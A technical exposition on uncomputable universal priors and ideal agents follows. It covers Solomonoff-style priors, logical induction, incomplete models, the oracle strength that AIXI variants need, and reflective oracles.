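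One can add any other limit computable measure in the same way, but the process never ends. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, proves that no limit computable semimeasure dominates all the limit computable measures. Of the seven classes of measures and semimeasures he compares, the largest that a limit computable prior can dominate is the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, which includes M. Limit computable priors can dominate larger classes than this, but there is no largest such class. Adding laws one at a time also requires somebody to think of each law first, which a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

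### Programs that may revise their output

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber found a natural class that includes the halting sequence without adding it by hand. The monotone machines that define M can never erase what they have written. Schmidhuber's machines can change their earlier output, and a program counts as describing a sequence if it changes each bit only finitely many times. A program can then describe the halting sequence by writing a 0 for each program and changing that 0 to a 1 if the program halts.

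Schmidhuber studies the possible histories of a universe. In one example, the events that look random to the inhabitants follow the halting sequence. No program can print this history without correcting earlier parts of its output, but a short program that makes such corrections describes the history completely.

A general machine may change its output in any way, while an enumerable output machine may only move its output forwards in alphabetical order, for example by turning a 0 into a 1. An enumerable output machine can still produce the halting sequence and Omega, whose approximations only rise. On these machines, the first n digits of Omega have a description of the order of log n bits, while on monotone machines they need about n bits.

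Restricting programs to enumerable output machines makes complexity limit computable. To estimate the length of the shortest description of x, one runs all programs in parallel and lists those whose current output is x. If a program's output moves past x, one can remove the program permanently because its output can never return to x. The length of the shortest program on the list eventually stops changing. On a general machine, a program's output may leave x and come back many times, and Schmidhuber uses another version of Berry's argument to prove that the corresponding complexity is not even limit computable.

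The prior S(x) is the probability that a universal enumerable output machine, fed random bits, produces a final output that begins with x. Schmidhuber proves that S dominates every semimeasure in a class that includes S and all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure belongs to this class if a program can approximate from below the total probability of x and everything after it in alphabetical order. The probability of x alone is the difference between two such totals, so its estimates may rise and fall, but they converge, which makes S limit computable.

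S gives the halting sequence and Omega positive probability because a finite program describes each of them. A halting oracle is enough to calculate S's forecasts, and M's forecasts already require one, so replacing M with S requires no stronger oracle.

S still excludes its own diagonal sequence, which a general machine can describe. By Hutter's theorem, no limit computable prior covers everything that general machines describe, so moving to them does not help. The next unsolvable question is whether a general machine's output will settle. If a program's answers to this question always settled on the right one, a second program could run the first on the second's own code and do the opposite, as in the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. S gives zero probability to a box that always answers this question correctly.

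### Oracle complexity as a limit of ordinary complexity

A program whose guesses settle can compute the same things as a program with a halting oracle. A theorem first proved by Nikolay Vereshchagin describes the oracle's effect on complexity using only ordinary programs that halt. Let C(x|n) be the length of the shortest program, not necessarily self-delimiting, that prints x when it receives the number n as extra input. Let C′(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x with a halting oracle and no extra input. Then, up to a constant,

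C′(x) = lim sup C(x|n) as n grows

The upper limit on the right is the largest value that C(x|n) takes for infinitely many n. The theorem needs an upper limit because some numbers are codes for x, and a program that receives one of them only has to decode it.

In one direction, n acts as a time limit. An oracle program that prints x makes only finitely many queries about whether programs halt. If n is large enough, every queried program that halts does so within n steps. An ordinary program that receives n can therefore answer these queries by running the queried programs for n steps, so C(x|n) is at most C′(x) plus a constant for all large n.

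*Limit complexities revisited [once more]* (Bienvenu, Muchnik and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof of the other direction. Suppose C(x|n) is below k for all large n. For each n, let Un be the set of strings whose complexity given n is below k, so that Un has fewer than 2^k members. If an oracle program can produce a list of at most 2^k strings, one of which is x, then k bits are enough to specify x by its place in the list.

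A halting oracle cannot determine which strings belong to Un for all large n, so the program instead goes through all pairs of a string u and a starting point N. For each pair, it asks the oracle whether adding u to every Un from N onwards would push any of these sets above 2^k members. If so, it skips the pair; otherwise it adds u to those sets and to the list. The program never skips x when N is large enough, because x is already in all those sets. The list cannot exceed 2^k strings, because all the strings on it belong to the same Un once n is large.

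Bienvenu and colleagues prove the same result for self-delimiting programs and for −log2 M. Up to a constant factor, M′(x) is the lower limit of M(x|n), which is M for a universal machine that receives n as extra input. So an extremely large number helps the prior as much as the halting oracle does. *Limit Complexities, Minimal Descriptions, and $n$-Randomness* (2022) gives a proof of Denis Hirschfeldt's theorem that the upper limit of the conditional complexity stays the same if n is replaced by a shortest program for n, even though that program also reveals the complexity of n, which no program can calculate from n alone.

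M′ is still unusable, because no program can tell when n is large enough. Even with an oracle, M′ does no better than coin tossing, up to a constant, on sequences that are random relative to that oracle. These are the sequences with infinitely many beginnings whose plain complexity, measured without the oracle, is within some fixed constant of their length. An infinite sequence of coin tosses has this property with probability 1. Omega lacks it because the plain complexity of its first n digits falls short of n by an amount that grows without limit, although their self-delimiting complexity never falls short by more than a constant.

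### Descriptions in set theory

Dai proposed skipping all the levels of oracles and measuring complexity by the length of a description in set theory. If the language has 20 symbols, each description of l symbols adds 20^−l to the weight of the object it describes. Set theory can define the halting sequence, the halting problem for oracle machines and every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so all of these receive positive probability.

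This prior is much harder to calculate than M′, and it may not even be well defined. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The usual axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Dai answered that the description adds weight to whichever number is correct, even if nobody can find out which. He compared this difficulty to the problem of using M, and hoped that a general theory of uncertainty about mathematics would handle both. His answer assumes that the hypothesis is either true or false, which some philosophers of mathematics deny.

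#### The arguments from Tarski and Berry

Dai soon saw that his prior also gives zero probability to a device that decides every truth of set theory. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of a sufficiently rich language can define truth for that language. If one did, the language would contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. The complete list of truths of set theory therefore has no finite description in set theory. Adding a symbol for truth makes that list describable, but the enlarged language has its own list of truths, which it cannot describe.

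Dai's second argument adapts Berry's paradox. Given any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, let x be the smallest number to which P assigns a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3, where 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. This description of x is short, so a universal distribution should give x a much higher probability than P does, which means P is not universal.

One reply is that the description is illegitimate because nobody can use it to compute x. If P is computable and has a short program, so does x, and the argument correctly shows that P is not universal. But if P is a universal distribution of Solomonoff's kind, a program can approximate its values only from below, so it can never confirm that a value is under the threshold. A machine with a halting oracle can confirm this and find x. A prior for oracle machines therefore gives x a far higher probability, but the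 same description applied to that prior describes a different number.

Dai accepted that the description is uncomputable but asked how anyone could rule out uncomputable physics that would let somebody find x and show it to us. Another commenter had in effect answered this by suggesting that it is best to treat such objects as random. A calculation with a smaller threshold supports this reply. With the 3↑↑↑3 in Dai's example, x would be too long for anyone to write out. If we lower that number to 2^1000, x has at most 1,001 binary digits, because the probabilities of all numbers with up to 1,001 digits could not otherwise sum to at most 1. It cannot have many fewer, because a universal distribution gives every much shorter number a higher probability. P's log loss on seeing x would therefore be about 1,000 bits, roughly the same as for predicting 1,000 coin tosses.

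The replies to the Tarski argument are less conclusive. A commenter argued that the device is impossible because it would have to answer questions about itself. Dai pointed out that it only has to decide statements of one particular logic, and the universe that contains it may need a richer language to describe it. He wanted a prior that, for every formal language, gives a positive probability to a device that decides that language's truths. The commenter replied that for any set of languages, no language in the set can define the combined truths of all of them. So a prior defined in one of those languages could not do what Dai asked for.

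Any prior, including a person's informal one, must give zero probability to almost all infinite sequences. Under any probability distribution, at most ten sequences can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. One can therefore number all the sequences with positive probability, but Cantor proved that one cannot number all infinite sequences.

Dai's complaint concerns only sequences that people can describe. But once P is defined, these include the sequence that always does the opposite of what P predicts. Someone who hears of this sequence and starts to take it seriously has replaced P with another prior. People can keep replacing their priors in this way, but no single distribution can represent all the replacements they might make.

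### Logical induction

The next approach drops the requirement that probabilities be final. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as a theorem prover produces more results. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Efficient programs, called traders, buy and sell these shares. The process is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

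*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that in a simpler market, which paid out only when the prover proved a sentence, the price of a sentence would be the probability that it is provable. If the axioms leave a program's halting undecided, shares in "it halts" and "it never halts" would both be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value shares in every world that is logically consistent with the proofs so far, so the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to one dollar in the limit.

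The prices converge, and their limits form a consistent probability distribution, P∞. P∞ gives a positive probability to every sentence that the axioms do not refute. A trader with one dollar could buy one share of such a sentence for at most 50 cents when the price falls below 1/2, another for at most 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price converged to zero, the trader would collect infinitely many shares for at most a dollar in total. Since the sentence might still be true, the possible profit would be unlimited, which the definition of a logical inductor forbids.

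A stronger theorem covers infinite lists of sentences. If a program can generate the list and the sentences are jointly consistent with the axioms, P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them being true. To use P∞ to predict data, one adds symbols b1, b2, b3, ... that the axioms do not constrain, and lets bi mean that the i-th bit is 1. The probability P∞ gives to any string is then at least a fixed multiple of M's, but M does not dominate P∞. For example, P∞ gives positive probability to the data being a consistent list of answers to all questions of arithmetic that agrees with the usual axioms. M gives this zero probability, because otherwise a program with random input would have a positive chance of printing such a list, which is impossible.

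#### Does the law about the box survive?

The law that the box is always right consists of the sentences "bi holds exactly when program i halts", one for each i. A program can list these sentences. They are consistent with the axioms because the axioms do not restrict the new symbols, so each bi can take the truth value of "program i halts". P∞ therefore gives the whole law a positive probability, unlike M.

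This is weaker than a positive probability for the actual halting sequence. Suppose the axioms are ZF's, and program i searches for a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this search never halts, so P∞ still assigns positive probability to its halting. So in some of the worlds P∞ allows, the law holds but bi is 1. The law determines the right answer for programs that the axioms settle, but for the others it only requires the box's output to match whatever is true in a given world.

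To specify the actual sequence, we would need to add "program i never halts" for every program that runs forever. No program can list these statements, so the theorem about infinite lists does not apply to them, and it leaves open whether the actual halting sequence has positive probability under P∞. If the sequence has zero probability, correct answers might not confirm the law. Each time the box correctly outputs "never halts" for an undecided program, the worlds in which that program halts are ruled out. The law then loses the part of its probability that came from those worlds, while other explanations of the record might lose less.

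The counting trick limits this loss. Let N be the number of the first million programs that halt, and consider the claim that the law holds and exactly N of these programs halt. This claim implies every correct answer and can be described in about 32 bits plus a constant. P∞ gives every sentence that the axioms do not refute a probability of at least a constant times 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the sentence's shortest description. So the law together with the correct record keeps a probability of at least about 2^−32 times a constant.

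P∞ is limit computable, so it gives zero probability to a diagonal sequence. Keeping the process computable means that nobody knows how close a given day's prices are to their limits. If every price were set to zero on the 23rd day, the process would still be a logical inductor. The guarantees about P∞ apply to the limit, which no user of the process reaches.

### Models that describe only part of the data

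All the priors so far must assign probabilities to every bit. Vanessa Kosoy's approach allows a hypothesis to describe only some features of the data. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability measures, so any mixture of two measures in the set is also in it. The model is correct if the set contains the measure that generates the data.

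For example, the rule that every second bit repeats the one before corresponds to the set of all measures that give this rule probability 1. The other bits can come from any source, including an opponent who sees the forecasts. Another model might require each of a sensor's three possible readings to have a probability of at least 0.1. This covers every process observed through a sensor that replaces the true reading with a random one 30% of the time. A model of the aliens' box could require that any program the box labels as non-halting is still running at every later check, without constraining how the box labels programs.

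Kosoy proves that for any countable set of incomplete models, under mild conditions, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge with probability 1 to every correct model in the set. The construction adapts the market from logical induction. Each model has gamblers who are sure to make money if the model is correct and the forecasts disagree with it. The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group cannot make a profit, which limits what each can win. If the forecasts kept disagreeing with a correct model, one of its gamblers would win without limit, so the disagreement must disappear.

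The theorem also covers models that give probabilities. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* asks what M would do if a fair coin produced the odd bits and an uncomputable opponent, who could see all the earlier bits, chose the even ones. It is not known whether M's forecasts for the odd bits must converge to 1/2. The forecasts of Kosoy's forecaster for those bits converge to 1/2 if its set includes this model.

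The set may include a model that is certain of the halting sequence, since the theorem does not require the models to be computable. But the proof only shows that a forecaster exists. It does not give an algorithm or a rate of convergence. Kusum obtains a rate for a predictor that uses a reflective oracle, which sometimes answers at random. The models there give computable lower and upper limits for the probability of each next bit. If both limits can be described together in K bits, the expected sum of the squared distances from the forecasts to the range between the limits is at most about (K · ln 2)/2. This has the same form as the bound in Solomonoff's convergence theorem, but it holds even if the rest of the data come from an uncomputable source.

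Kosoy's forecaster does not assign a probability to a model being correct, and its guarantee is weaker than that of a Bayesian whose prior gives the true source positive weight. Such a Bayesian's forecasts eventually become reliable about the entire future, while Kosoy's become reliable only over a period whose length is chosen in advance. That is enough to predict the box's next thousand answers, but not to price a ticket that pays a dollar if the box ever makes a mistake.

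## How strong an oracle an ideal agent needs

An agent has to choose actions as well as make forecasts, and its actions affect what it will observe. In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to agents by defining AIXI, which uses a universal prior to predict the results of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. A halting oracle is enough to calculate M's forecasts. Whether it is enough for AIXI depends on how close to the optimum the agent must come, and on whether rewards still count if the history later ends.

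### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ from its environment, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite.

An environment ν gives the probability ν(e₁…eₖ ‖ a₁…aₖ) of receiving the percepts e₁…eₖ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₖ. Percepts may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Like the semimeasures in M's mixture, they may lose probability, which means that the environment may stop producing percepts. The prior is a weighted sum of all these environments:

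ξ(e₁…eₖ ‖ a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(e₁…eₖ ‖ a₁…aₖ)

A discount function γ gives the reward at step k the weight γ(k). The weights have a finite sum, so rewards in the distant future count for little. If γ(k) is 0.99^k, for example, all rewards after the next 459 steps together have less than 1% of the remaining weight.

At step t, AIXI takes the action aₜ that maximises

Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ [ γ(t) · rₜ · ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) + … + γ(m) · rₘ · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) ]

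in the limit as m grows. Each sum runs over the possible percepts at one step, and each maximum picks the best action for the history reached by then. Dividing the result by the probability of the percepts so far and by the total remaining discount gives the action's value, a number between 0 and 1. The divisor is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice.

Because the maxima come inside the sums, the plan accounts for what the agent will learn. Suppose the agent has two levers and two steps left, and rewards at both steps count equally. One lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The other gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. Pulling the safe lever twice yields 1.2. Starting with the uncertain lever yields only 0.5 on average at the first step, but the agent then knows which lever is better and gets 1 or 0.6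 at the second, for an expected total of 1.3.

### Ties between actions

The prior ξ is the first source of uncomputability in this definition, because a program can approximate it only from below. Since rewards are never negative, the expression above also rises as the bounds on ξ improve and the plan gets longer. An action's value is a ratio of two such rising quantities, so it is limit computable, like M's forecasts.

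Uncomputability arises again when the agent compares the values of two actions. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate both values to any accuracy, and if they differ, it will eventually find out which is higher. If they are equal, no level of accuracy will show that they are, so the machine cannot tell that either action would do.

This second difficulty remains even if the agent knows its environment and the environment is computable. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 at every step, and another gives 1 until program p halts and 0 from then on. The buttons are equally good exactly when p never halts.

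Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, worked out how strong an oracle various agents need. AIMU knows its environment, which is a computable measure. AINU also knows its environment, but a program can approximate that environment only from below. Knowledge-seeking agents pursue information instead of reward, here up to a fixed horizon. The iterative version of AIXI counts only rewards in histories that never end. In the table, a second-level oracle decides halting for programs that use a halting oracle, and a third-level oracle decides it for programs that use a second-level one. Agents that need no more than a halting oracle are limit computable.

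| Agent | Enough for the exact optimum | Enough to come within ε | Proved lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | halting oracle | no oracle | none given |
| AINU | second-level oracle | halting oracle | in some environments, a halting oracle is too weak for the optimum, and no program comes within ε |
| AIXI | second-level oracle | halting oracle | no program computes the optimum on any universal machine; on some machines, coming within ε means solving the halting problem |
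| AIXI, iterative version | third-level oracle | second-level oracle | on some machines, a halting oracle is too weak even to come within ε |
| Knowledge-seeking agents | second-level oracle | halting oracle | none given |

The lower bound for AINU uses an environment that first shows the agent a number n. If the agent then takes action β, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it takes action α, the environment draws a random input, runs program n on it, and gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts. Every input has a positive probability, so α is as good as β only if program n halts on every input. If the agent always takes α in a tie, its choice shows whether program n halts on every input, which a halting oracle cannot decide.

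This proof depends on the rule for ties, since an agent that always took β would be optimal without any calculation. To remove that dependence, let n be the number of a program that consults a halting oracle, and arrange the rewards so that α loses a little value if the program prints 1 and β loses a little if it prints 0. The environment can do this by drawing a random text, reading it as a record of the program's run, and giving a reward once it finds a mistake. If the record is correct and ends in the result that counts against the agent's action, the environment searches forever and never gives the reward. If a program with a halting oracle could compute the agent's choices, a second such program could compute what the agent does when given the second program's own number, then print the result that makes this action the worse one.

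Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute an optimal policy for AIXI, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. If some program could, a computable environment could run it, give reward 0 while the agent follows the program's policy, and give reward 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. This environment has some positive weight w in AIXI's prior. AIXI learns to predict the results of following its own policy, so while its rewards stay at 0, the value it expects from continuing falls towards 0. The value of departing stays at least w, because the data always fit this environment. At some point departing is therefore the best action, so the program's policy isn't optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

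Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but their theorems prove this only for the iterative version. For the version defined above, they show that a second-level oracle is enough and that some versions must solve the halting problem, but they leave open exactly how strong an oracle is needed. The answer depends on how often ties occur. If only finitely many histories led to ties, a program could store an optimal action for each, and this version of AIXI would be limit computable.

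### Coming within ε of the optimum

An agent that accepts a small loss does not need to detect ties. It can calculate the values accurately enough that taking the action with the highest estimate loses at most ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, and so on, for a total loss of at most ε. A halting oracle is enough for all these calculations, so the resulting policy is limit computable. The tolerance can shrink over time at any computable rate, which makes the policy's value converge to the optimal value. In the example with the two buttons, the agent needs no oracle. It runs p until the remaining steps have too little weight to matter, and presses either button if p is still running.

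On some universal machines, even an approximate AIXI has to solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives most of its weight to an environment they designed. This environment behaves like ξ until the observations encode a number n. One action then gives reward 1/2 forever, while the other gives reward 1 forever if program n halts and 0 forever if it does not. The better action has a value at least 1/8 higher, so any policy within 1/9 of the optimum must take it, and the choice reveals whether program n halts.

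On other machines, a computable policy can be almost optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy π. For each environment, the prior adds a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The copies receive all but a fraction ε of the weight. While the agent follows π, each copy assigns the same probabilities to percepts as its original, so observations never raise the original's weight relative to the copy's. Departing from π is therefore worth at most ε, so π is within ε of optimal on every history it can produce.

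If ε is 1/1000, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can simulate the ordinary one with a 10-bit prefix. Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant number of bits to M's total prediction loss, but in AIXI a short prefix can determine whether the agent ever explores. Leike concludes that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior, whereas Hutter had expected it to be universally optimal.

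A more objective standard, which does not depend on a choice of prior, requires the agent's average shortfall from the optimal value to go to zero in every computable environment, including random ones. AIXI fails this standard because it explores too little. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets it for discount functions whose horizon grows slowly enough. BayesExp explores for a period whenever it expects to learn enough by doing so, and otherwise acts like AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that a version of BayesExp built from approximate policies meets the same standard and is limit computable. A halting oracle is therefore enough to meet this standard.

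### Acting before a deadline

If a policy is limit computable, a program's successive outputs eventually settle on the right action. If computing the policy requires a second-level oracle, the outputs may keep changing forever for some histories, so more computing time may not help.

An agent with a deadline has to act on its current guess without knowing whether more computation would change it. It cannot undo a bad action the way a forecaster can replace a bad forecast once it has a better approximation, and some environments contain traps that the agent can never escape.

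If a program decides when each calculation stops, the agent follows a computable policy, whatever ideal it was approximating. The environment that rewards only departures from that policy then gives the agent a reward of 0 forever, while an agent that departs at the first step receives 1 at every step. A program only slightly longer than the agent's own defines this environment. A longer calculation may change the agent's policy enough to gain reward in this environment, but the new policy is also computable, so another environment constructed in the same way gives it 0 forever.

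### Rewards in histories that end

AIXI's formula weights each reward by the probability that the history lasts long enough to include it. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon, the iterative one, fixes a final step m, counts only histories that reach it, and then lets m grow, so rewards in a history that ends count for nothing. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever, an agent using the iterative definition takes the second action and so fails to maximise expected reward.

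The iterative definition is also harder to compute when the horizon is infinite, because more histories drop out as m grows and the totals can fall as well as rise. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that with a fixed lifetime the two definitions need equally strong oracles, and a halting oracle is enough to come within ε of the optimal value. With an infinite horizon, the iterative definition needs an oracle one level stronger, while the other needs the same oracle as before. The two definitions agree in any environment that never loses probability.

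### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

Lost probability affects an agent's decisions, so it needs an interpretation. The usual interpretation is that it is the chance that the history ends, which for the agent means death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that it could equally represent ignorance about what happens next. A semimeasure then stands for the set of probability measures obtained by distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations in every possible way. They study a cautious agent that uses the lowest expected utility in the set. For these semimeasures, this equals the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value to non-additive probabilities.

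Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and the reward at step t has weight 2^−t. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that no percept arrives. Always taking the safe action has a value of 1. On the death reading, always taking the risky action has a value of 2/3, because the agent receives the reward at step t only with probability 2^−t. On the ignorance reading, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, which raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3. The safe policy is therefore better on the death reading, and the risky policy is better on the ignorance reading. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would give no reward and the two readings would agree.

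Wyeth and Hutter prove that, on the ignorance reading, a program can approximate both the value of a policy and the optimal value from below. The theorem requires that the utility is never negative and that a long enough beginning of the history almost determines it. A program must also be able to approximate both the utility and the environment from below. For the value of a given policy, the same must be true of the probabilities of the histories that the policy produces in that environment.

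The death reading has the same property if rewards are never negative and 0 is among them, since the two readings then agree. It can lose the property when rewards may be negative. If all rewards are zero or below, every newly discovered chance of survival lowers the expected total, so a program can approximate the value from above but usually not from below. Adding a constant to every reward does not fix this. It raises every policy's value equally on the ignorance reading, where the history never ends, but makes long histories more attractive on the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter also cite earlier work on agents with negative rewards that seek death on the death reading.

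The theorem does not reduce the oracle that an approximately optimal AIXI needs, because Leike and Hutter's construction requires only limit computable values. It does help show that time-limited versions of AIXI converge, although their convergence also depends on the proof system they use. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. For a universal prior, reading missing probability as death seems harder to defend than reading it as ignorance, because the missing probability comes from programs that stop printing, whether or not anything in the world threatens the agent. An agent whose prior contained only genuine measures, like Wyeth's mixture for prediction, would not have to choose between the readings.

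### A world that contains AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this to a world with two AIXI agents. Suppose the first agent's actions determine what the second observes, and the first can see how the second responds. If one of the first agent's hypotheses described the second correctly, a program could find the second agent's next action by raising lower bounds on each action's probability until one exceeded 1/2. That program would compute AIXI, which is impossible, so the first agent's hypotheses do not include the true environment.

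Giving both agents' hypotheses access to a halting oracle does not help, because computing AIXI for the larger class of hypotheses requires a stronger oracle. Kusum describes the same regress for predictors, and reflective oracles remove it.

Without a correct hypothesis, AIXI is no longer guaranteed to learn the value of its own policy, but it does not necessarily fail. The log-loss bound still holds, so ξ predicts the percepts nearly as well as any environment in its class. If two copies of AIXI settled into a simple routine, their record would even be computable. But a plan also depends on predictions about actions the agent never takes, which the log-loss bound does not cover.

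A related problem is that AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world, much as a video game player does not expect the game to compute which buttons they will press. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct alternative, joint AIXI, which uses M to predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. Programs that predicted the agent's past actions gain weight, so an action counts as evidence about the environment. This resembles evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates as well as by what it causes.

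Joint AIXI chooses its actions to maximise reward, and they may not follow a pattern M can learn. Wyeth and Hutter therefore allow an adversary to choose them. In their simplest environment, each action is a bit and the reward is the same bit, so every second bit of the record repeats the one before. Lattimore and colleagues had shown that M can fail to learn this rule. So for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's prior gives to all the rewards so far falls to zero. Under AIXI's own prior ξ, this probability never drops below a positive constant, because ξ gives the copying environment a fixed weight.

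An agent in this environment does best by always choosing 1, which would produce a computable record that M learns. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequence of actions on which its predictions fail.

Normalising M fixes the prediction failure in deterministic environments. If a program can approximate such an environment from below and the percepts never stop, the normalised probability of the correct percept converges to 1, whatever actions the adversary chooses. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with random percepts, but the question is open.

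## Reflective oracles, which answer questions about their own users

A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult it, so it cannot let AIXI include itself among its hypotheses. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that may consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced it in *Reflective Oracles* to explain how players in a game could predict one another.

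### Queries and the liar machine

The machines can toss coins and consult the oracle. Each one reads the data so far and then prints a single bit, unless it runs forever. A query names a machine T, a history h and a threshold p, and asks whether T prints a 1 after h with probability above p. The oracle is reflective if for every T and h there is a number q with

P(T prints 1 after h) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T prints 0 after h)

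such that the answer is yes whenever p is below q and no whenever p is above q. If p equals q, the oracle may answer at random, with a fixed probability of yes and a fresh draw for each call. If T is certain to print a bit, the two bounds coincide, and q is the probability that the bit is a 1.

The liar machine shows why the oracle must be able to answer randomly. This machine contains its own text, as any program can, and asks the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2. It prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let r be the probability of a yes, so the machine prints 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, but then 1 − r would be 0. If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, but then 1 − r would be 1. Only r = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle must answer yes or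 no with equal probability.

Asking the oracle twice does not restore the paradox. Suppose a machine prints 0 if both answers are yes and 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the machine prints 1 with probability 1 − r². This must again equal 1/2, so the oracle answers yes about 71% of the time.

A machine can still measure q to any accuracy. It queries the oracle at the threshold 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on, halving the interval each time. If a threshold equals q, either answer leaves q at one end of the remaining interval, so n queries always locate q to within 2^−n.

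### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to answer every query about every machine consistently. To prove that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues use what amounts to two infinite tables. The first gives the probability of a yes for each query. The second gives each machine, at each stage of its run, a value between 0 and 1 that stands for its probability of printing a 1. The tables constrain each other:

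- The probability of a yes is 1 if the machine's value is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, it can be anything from 0 to 1.
- A machine that prints 1 has value 1, and a machine that prints 0 has value 0. Before an ordinary step, a machine has the same value as after it. Before a coin toss or a query, its value is the average over the possible next stages, weighted by their probabilities.

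Any pair of tables that obeys these rules gives a reflective oracle. The rules assign each pair a set of revised pairs, and a pair obeys the rules if it belongs to its own set. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the sets to be convex, which they are because the oracle can answer randomly when the value equals the threshold. If it had to give a definite yes or no in that case, the sets would have gaps and the liar machine would have no consistent answer.

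This proof gives no method for finding the tables. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a program whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle. At stage k, the program has provisional answers to the first k queries, with each probability a multiple of 2^−k. It checks them by running the machines in those queries for k steps. If the answers pass, it looks for a refinement that also covers the next query; if no refinement passes, it backtracks. Rounding a true reflective oracle gives answers that pass at every stage, so the search can always continue. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the program revises its choice there only finitely often, which makes the resulting oracle limit computable.

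### Comparison with a halting oracle

If a machine runs forever without printing, the oracle must give every stage of its run the same value, but that value can be any number from 0 to 1. The oracle can therefore split the missing probability between 1 and 0 in many ways. If a machine prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the probability q that the oracle assigns to 1 can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

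Because of this freedom, the oracle's answers don't always show whether a program halts. Suppose T runs a program and prints 1 if the program halts. Then q is 1 if the program halts, but may be any number, including 1, if it runs forever. An answer of no therefore proves that the program never halts, but an answer of yes doesn't prove that it halts.

Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. Their argument shows that no program can do so with any limit computable one. If a program could decide halting with such an oracle, a machine could use that program to calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes to any query. A new liar machine could calculate this probability for the query about itself and print the less likely bit. Its output would be deterministic, so the oracle's answer would have to be certain and correct, but the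 machine would always print the opposite bit. A limit computable reflective oracle is therefore weaker than a halting oracle, though no ordinary program can compute it either.

Other reflective oracles are much stronger. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that any probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle, since the oracle can assign any forecasts to a machine that never prints. An oracle whose forecasts for such a machine match the halting sequence decides halting.

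### A class that contains its own dominant predictor

For a fixed reflective oracle, each machine defines a predictor whose probability for a 1 after any history is the number q in the definition. These predictors are probability measures because the oracle assigns to the outcomes 0 and 1 any probability lost when a machine fails to halt. They include every computable measure, and a program can list them all by listing the machines.

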